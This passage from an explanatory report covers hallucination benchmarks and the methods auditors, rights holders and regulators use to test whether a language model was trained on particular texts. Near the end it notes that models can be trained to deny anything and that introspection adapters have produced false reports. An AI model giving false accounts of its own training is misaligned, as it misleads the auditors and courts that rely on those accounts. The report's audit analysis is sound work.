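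Kalai and colleagues propose adding such penalties to mainstream benchmarks and stating the threshold in the instructions. One model can then adapt to every penalty, whereas with a hidden threshold, a model that abstains more will score better under some penalties and one that guesses more will score better under others. Their proof concerns the best strategy on a test, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing in real models comes from the way developers test them.

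### How often current models guess

The company Artificial Analysis runs a test that does penalize errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. For example, one asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models can't search the web, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong. Another language model grades the answers, and the results give

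hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / (all questions).

The first formula measures how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't give the correct answer. In November 2026 this rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

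The October figures also make it possible to work out roughly what happens in every 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17.3 | 17 | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 4.6 | 37 | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2.1 | 50 | 46 |

Which model is best depends on the penalty for an error. Opus scores highest if errors carry no penalty, and Carbon does if each error loses one point. If each error loses nine points, Argon scores highest with about 29 points, ahead of Carbon with 17 and Opus with −91. The models might have answered differently if the prompt had stated these penalties.

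A low hallucination rate alone doesn't prove that a model can tell what it knows. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, but it declines half of them at random. It would then get 30 right and 20 wrong, so its hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of all questions it didn't answer correctly) would fall from 100% to 29% without any self-knowledge. But 40% of the answers it did give would still be wrong.

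Argon did much better than that: only about 4% of its answers were wrong. If it had declined at random, it would have needed to know the answers to about 96% of the questions, but the highest accuracy listed in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is 68%. Argon must therefore have declined selectively, using some sign of which answers it was likely to get wrong. The test can't show whether that sign was familiarity, the apparent difficulty of the question or doubts that arose during reasoning.

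Conversely, a high rate doesn't prove that a model lacks such a signal. When OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the rate fell from 92% to 51% while accuracy rose only modestly (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Either a change in policy or a better internal signal could explain this, and the scores can't be used to distinguish between them.

The rates also depend on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Argon's rate at 15% in September, on the earlier version of the test. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Argon's rate on the new version was 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed, from 51% to 50%. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement gave Astra a "hallucination rate" of 4.2% and, later the same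 day, 2%. The large gap between those figures and Artificial Analysis' suggests that OpenAI was measuring something different.

Guessing now also affects a widely used index of overall model ability, in which Artificial Analysis (2026) gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucinations. For a model with 50 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 40 refusals, guessing once more instead of refusing would raise its expected score only if the guess had more than about a 56% chance of being right.

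### Training-data counts and the model's confidence

A familiarity signal is at best an indirect sign of how much relevant text was in the training data. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) instead indexed the 1.3 trillion tokens used to train the open RedPajama models, which have 3 and 7 billion parameters. They counted how often phrases from each question and answer appeared in that data, then tested whether these counts were a better predictor of errors than the model's confidence, measured as the average log-probability of the tokens in its answer.

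On their own, the counts were weak predictors. For two sets of general-knowledge questions, TriviaQA and NQ-Open, counts of phrases from the question had an AUC of about 0.6. For CoQA, where the model finds the answer in a given passage, these counts had no predictive value. Confidence was a better predictor throughout.

The researchers also trained classifiers on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so random guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the accuracy of the best classifier of each kind for the 7-billion-parameter model.

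| Questions | Confidence alone | With training-data counts |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.6% | 78.1% |
| NQ-Open | 64.2% | 73.3% |
| CoQA | 71.2% | 72.8% |

The improvements on TriviaQA and CoQA are small. The improvement on NQ-Open is larger but uncertain, because accuracy varied between repetitions with a standard deviation of 12.6 percentage points for confidence alone and 6.6 with the counts. The classifiers given the counts also received the log-probability of the question, so the counts may not account for all of the gain.

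Phrase counts are a crude measure of coverage. In one of the researchers' examples, the question is who wrote the *Communist Manifesto*, published on 21 February 1848. The phrase "on Feb 21" occurs about 29,000 times in the data, but nearly all of those occurrences must be unrelated to the book. Very common answers were often wrong, perhaps because the model falls back on stock phrases when it has nothing better. Counting documents that mention both the subject and the correct answer, as Kandpal and colleagues did, might predict errors better. But a program checking a new answer wouldn't have the correct one, so it could count only documents that support the model's answer.

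### Familiar names and unfamiliar problems

Even with a perfect measure of familiarity, a model would sometimes answer when it should say it does not know. It can recognize a name without knowing the detail in question, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku recognized Andrej Karpathy and then credited him with someone else's paper. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different title and year, all wrong. If the chatbots had decided whether to answer based only on how familiar the name was, all three would still have answered.

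The opposite mistake is to decline a question the model could work out. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts it answered 2 or 3, although the correct answer is 1. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, went through the word letter by letter and got it right. A model can count letters this way even if the answer is not in its training data, so a model that declined every unfamiliar question would decline many it could solve.

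For such questions, the model has to judge its answer after reasoning rather than its familiarity with the question. Comparing several answers can help. DeepSeek-V3 gave inconsistent counts, and it gave three different birthdays for Kalai even though his name may have been familiar. But a model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago could name it as his birthplace every time, and neither the familiar name nor the consistent answers would reveal the error.

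## What can an auditor prove about the presence or absence of data?

A familiarity signal can be useful to a model even if it is often wrong. A novelist who sues a developer needs stronger evidence, because she must convince a judge that the model would have been very unlikely to behave as it does if the developer had not trained it on her book.

### The model nobody can train

No membership test can show this for a commercial model, according to Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*. For a text x, the error rate that matters is

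false-positive rate = P(the test flags x | the developer trained the same model without x).

To estimate it, an auditor would have to train that model many times without x. Outsiders don't know the rest of the training data or the exact method, and retraining would cost far too much.

To estimate how often a test would wrongly flag a text x, auditors usually measure how often it flags other texts that were certainly not in the data. The two rates can be very different. Suppose that, without training on x, the model's loss on x would be 0 in half of all training runs and 1 in the other half, while its loss on every other text outside the data is always 1. A test that flags losses below 0.5 never flags the other texts, but it wrongly flags x in half of the runs.

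The comparison texts may also differ from x in age or style, the flaw that inflated early results on WikiMIA. Choosing texts from just before and just after the cutoff makes the groups more alike, but the developer may have collected the source of those texts years before the cutoff.

The argument applies to proof from a membership test alone. A claimant in a civil case often has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not, so a test with an approximate error rate could still support other evidence, such as a leaked list of sources.

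### Published and unpublished texts

Dataset inference tests a whole collection instead of a single document. Maini, Jia and colleagues, in *LLM Dataset Inference*, have an author supply published texts and similar texts that nobody else has seen. The auditor then takes three steps:

1. Split both sets in half and run 52 membership tests on the first halves.
2. Fit a linear formula that combines the scores to separate published from unpublished texts as well as possible.
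3. Apply the formula to the second halves and check whether the published texts look more like members on average than chance would explain.

The researchers tried this on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and 20 parts of the Pile, using 1,000 training texts and 1,000 held-out texts from each part. All 20 p-values were 0.01 or lower. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference. When both sets were held-out texts, every p-value was above 0.5.

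The method needs unpublished texts that differ from the published ones only by chance, because the formula in the second step will use any difference between the two sets. The Pile has such texts, but most authors don't. Maini and colleagues suggest using rejected drafts, but a final version is usually more polished than its drafts.

Publishing a book also changes the rest of the web, because other people write about it. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked the name "Harry Potter" at random and could as easily have chosen "Leo Osborne", and that a developer removes every excerpt of the books from its training data. The model would still assign the published text a higher probability than a version about Leo Osborne, because it has trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter. For the same reason, a model's ability to summarize a book is weak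 evidence that the book was in its data, although some authors who sued OpenAI relied on such summaries.

### Random markers

An author can avoid both problems by adding something random and meaningless to a text before publishing it. For example, a news site could put a random nine-digit number in the code of each page, where readers won't see it. The auditor later ranks the real number among random alternatives by the model's loss. If there are N candidates in total and the test flags the real one only when it is among the best k, then

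false-positive rate ≤ k/N.

Suppose an auditor concludes that a model was trained on a number if the real one ranks among the model's top 100 of 10,000 candidates. The false-positive rate is then at most 1%. This holds for any model, because a number that wasn't in the training data is no more likely to rank highly than the other candidates. The auditor doesn't need to train anything.

The formula limits false accusations but not misses. A number that occurs once would probably leave too faint a trace to rank so high. Using many separate numbers can make up for this. If a site uses a different number on each of 200 pages, about 100 should rank in the better half by chance, and 120 or more would do so only about 0.3% of the time.

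Markers can't help with books already in circulation, and a developer may strip hidden text from web pages. A watermark is harder to strip because it spreads the random choice through the wording. Software divides the vocabulary at random into two lists and uses words from one of them slightly more often. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected training on watermarked text when it made up as little as 5% of the training data, but few publishers supply close to that share of a large model's data.

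### Long verbatim passages

If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage, chance is an implausible explanation. Zhang and colleagues express this roughly as

false-positive rate ≲ (prompts tried) / (plausible continuations),

assuming that the continuations are about equally likely beforehand. Nobody can count the plausible continuations of a news story, but there are vastly more of them than of "1 2 3 4".

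The usual minimum length for a match to count as evidence of memorization is 50 tokens, or about 37 words, according to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026). Cooper wrote the note after prospective plaintiffs asked about a study that counted matches of only five words. Many such matches could be common phrases, and the study's prompts contained detailed summaries that might have supplied some of the matching wording. Cooper also faults the study for not repeating the measurement on books the models could not have memorized.

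Cooper, Lemley and colleagues included such controls in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). For overlapping passages throughout 200 books, they computed the probability that a model would continue with exactly the next 50 tokens. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average token probability of about 87%.

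One control used books published in 2025, after the training data cutoff for Meta's Llama 3.1 models. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage reached the threshold. In one of these novels, the highest probability among about 62,000 passages was about 1 in 10 quadrillion. The other control used Phi 4, which its developer had not trained on whole copyrighted books. On a book of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates, Phi 4 passed the threshold only in four small areas, apparently where the book quotes famous texts such as the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

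The amount of text that could be extracted varied widely among books in the training data. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized the first *Harry Potter* book well enough that the researchers could generate nearly all of it. Passages that the model had at least a 1% probability of generating covered 91% of that book but only 0.4% of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, although both books were in the training data. An auditor who treated a failure to extract a book as proof that it was absent would wrongly clear the developer of using Kadrey's.

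A long match also doesn't show where the developer got the words. They may come from quotations, a pirated copy or near-duplicates. For example, models completed passages whose exact text Liu and colleagues had removed from the training data.

### The order of the training data

Developers usually shuffle their data before training. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use this random order as a ready-made marker. Models tend to retain recent examples better than earlier ones, so the researchers compute the rank correlation between

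(log-probability under the suspect model) − (log-probability under an independent model)

and each example's position in the training run. If the suspect model has no connection with that run, its probabilities can't depend on the shuffled order except by chance. The test therefore gives exact p-values, whatever the data contain.

The correlations were tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but a developer can test many examples. With a million examples, chance produces correlations of about 0.001, so a correlation of 0.01 would be overwhelming evidence. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, and all but six had p-values of at most about one in 100 million.

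The test also found an apparent mistake in public documentation. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, supposedly trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates, matched the order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

Kuditipudi and colleagues designed the test for developers who suspect that someone has copied their model. An outside auditor could use it to check that a disclosed training record belongs to the released model. The test can't show that the record is complete, because a developer could leave out a million books and the remaining documents would still show the correlation. It would also find little correlation if early and late documents left equal traces, as they did by the end of the OLMo-2 mid-training stage that Banaei and colleagues repeated.

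### A test for absence

All these methods can at best show that data was present. Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, propose a test called PRISM that looks for evidence of absence. It has five steps:

1. Choose a reference model that can't have trained on the dataset, for instance because its own data ended before the dataset appeared.
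2. Train a copy of the reference model on the dataset, and at the same time train it to imitate the target model's predictions. The copy stands in for the target as it would be if it had trained on the dataset.
3. Score every document with Min-K%++ under all three models, and rank the documents by score.
4. Compute Δ = (rank correlation between target and reference) − (rank correlation between target and trained copy).
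5. Repeat the fourth step on 10,000 random resamples of the documents. The p-value is roughly the share of resamples in which Δ is zero or less.

The idea is that the same documents tend to be hard to predict for different models that have not trained on them, whereas training on the documents changes their order of difficulty. Δ was 0.82 − 0.51 = 0.31 for arXiv papers that Pythia's 410-million-parameter model had not trained on. After the researchers trained the model further on those papers and 6 billion other tokens, Δ fell to about 0.05.

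PRISM correctly ruled out training on eight datasets for four Pythia models, with p-values of 0.0002 or less. For the further-trained model, it did not rule out any of the eight datasets added to the training. It did rule out training on held-out documents from seven of the eight sources, and was inconclusive on the eighth. Dataset inference detected only two of the five added datasets on which the researchers tried it.

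PRISM's null hypothesis is that Δ is zero or less, which is a statement about correlations, so a p-value of 0.0001 does not mean there is only a one in 10,000 chance that the model trained on the data. Rejecting the null hypothesis rules out training only if training always brings Δ down to zero or below. The evidence for that is poor, because it comes from a single model that had trained on the data, and Δ was still above zero on five of the eight datasets. PRISM avoided wrongly clearing the model of training on those five only because the results were too uncertain. If Δ for the arXiv papers had stayed at 0.05, testing about twice as many documents would have been enough to clear the model wrongly.

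Other choices did produce wrong answers. With a smaller reference model of 70 or 160 million parameters, PRISM cleared the further-trained model of training on three of the four datasets tested. Shetty and colleagues also chose how strongly the copy imitates the target by checking which settings kept the test from clearing a model they knew had trained on the data. An auditor of a commercial model has no model known to have trained on the data to check against.

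PRISM therefore detects a pattern that training often breaks, but a developer might train on a dataset too lightly to break it. In the OLMo-2 experiment, one exposure made each token of a document only about 2% more probable, which may hardly change a ranking. To measure how often PRISM wrongly clears a developer, an auditor would need many versions of the target model that did train on the dataset, and nobody can train those either.

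### Training records

Records of the training itself would be better evidence of absence. A developer could compute a hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the data) for each batch of training data and publish a signed list of the hashes as training proceeds. The developer then couldn't rewrite the record after a lawsuit begins. An auditor with the batches could check that they match the hashes and then search them. The auditor could also repeat the training to see whether the recorded data produce the released weights.

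| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed log | The developer committed to this list at this time | Whether the list is complete |
| Searchable corpus | Whether certain wording is in the disclosed data | Paraphrases and undisclosed data |
| Repeated training | Whether the listed data and settings produce this model | Additions too small to distinguish from computing noise |

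An auditor can test whether the list is complete only by repeating the training, because substantial extra data would have changed the weights. A full repeat would take about as much computation as the original training, but the auditor could start from saved checkpoints and repeat a random sample of the stages between them. If a developer hid data in 10 of 100 stages, repeating 20 would include at least one of them about 90% of the time. If all the hidden data were in one stage, the chance would be 20%.

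Even a perfect match shows only which texts the developer used. If another language model generated some of those texts, they could contain information from a book the developer excluded.

### Courts and disclosure rules

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that defendants in many US copyright cases concede that the training data contained copies of the works and argue that this was fair use, which needs no permission. In 2025, judges accepted that argument in cases against Anthropic and Meta, though the ruling for Meta stressed that the authors suing the company had offered little evidence of harm to their market. As of mid-2026, US courts had not decided whether a model that has memorized a work is itself a copy of it. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to treat such a model as a copy only if the work is easy to extract. Lemley has represented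 AI companies in some of these cases.

European courts have disagreed about whether a trained model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025, a Munich court found that ChatGPT's model contained copies of song lyrics, while the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. The Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, when it ruled against the music generator Suno and held that memorization in the model is itself reproduction, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The judges heard research on extraction and compared the model to an MP3 file, which also stores music imperfectly. Where courts follow this reasoning, a long verbatim passage from a model is evidence both that the developer used the work and that the model contains a copy of it.

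A chatbot can also repeat an article it has just looked up, so an auditor looking for traces of training has to test the model with its search tools switched off. In a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles, but the chatbot had presumably retrieved them to answer users' questions. The opinion, dated 3 November 2026, advises the EU's Court of Justice but does not bind it.

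The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. In its July 2025 template, the European Commission asks them to name large public datasets and the top 10% of scraped web domains by amount of content, but not individual pages or books. If a domain is listed, it is more plausible that the developer collected a particular article from it, but the developer may also have scraped unlisted domains that fell below the threshold. An auditor who treated the summary as a complete list would make the same mistake as the models Min and colleagues tested, which treated partial records as complete.

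### A rights holder

A rights holder can plant random markers in new work. For an older book, the best evidence available without the developer's help is that the model can reproduce long passages, provided that the same method doesn't extract passages from comparable books published after the training. If the model can't reproduce the book, an auditor may still be able to test a collection of documents. Thirteen matched pairs were enough in the OLMo-2 experiment, but the test required a nearly identical model trained without the documents. The remaining option is to ask a court to order access to the training data.

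A model's statement that it trained on the book is almost no evidence that it did, because the model may be repeating news reports or guessing from the book's fame. Even a structured question, such as the familiarity ranking of Janicki and colleagues, is weak evidence. If their old papers were all in the training data and the new ones were comparable, a pass by GPT-4o would raise the probability of membership from 50% to only 59%. A statement can still suggest where to look, and a long, accurate quotation is evidence whatever the model claims about its source.

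### A benchmark maker

Someone who writes test questions is in a better position because they can create the matched texts that dataset inference requires. They might write 2,000 questions, publish 1,000 chosen at random, and keep the rest secret. The comparison will also reflect the influence of web pages that discuss the published questions, but this is no longer a flaw because those pages can inflate scores too.

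An auditor may not need to prove that the questions were absent. If a model gets 75% right on both the published and the secret questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 4 percentage points, so leaks are unlikely to have raised the score on the published questions by more than that. The secret questions stay useful only if the developer does not keep them after testing. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) proposes releasing a model's internal activity on each question instead of the text, so that other models can answer the question but not train on it. This works only if nobody can practically reconstruct the question and the activity can be translated accurately for other models.

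A model's denial that it saw the questions should carry no weight here. The model may have learned from a paraphrase without being able to report it, and the difference in scores measures the effect directly.

### A regulator

A regulator may be able to demand things the other two can't, including the data, the checkpoints and the training code. It could start with the order test, which takes little compute, to check that a log belongs to the model, then search the data and rerun randomly chosen stages of training. The search should cover the full index, since a tool such as OLMoTrace displays only a small share of the matches. Without such access, the regulator could use PRISM to help decide which developers to examine first, but not to determine whether a developer obeyed a ban on certain data.

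The regulator should give a model's denial less weight than a signed statement from its developer. The developer has records and can face penalties for a false statement. A model's denial can't be sincere in any useful sense when the model has no record of the data, and its developer can train it to deny anything. With access to the weights, investigators could attach an introspection adapter to get more informative answers. But such adapters have produced false reports, so investigators should use the answers only as leads to check against the data.
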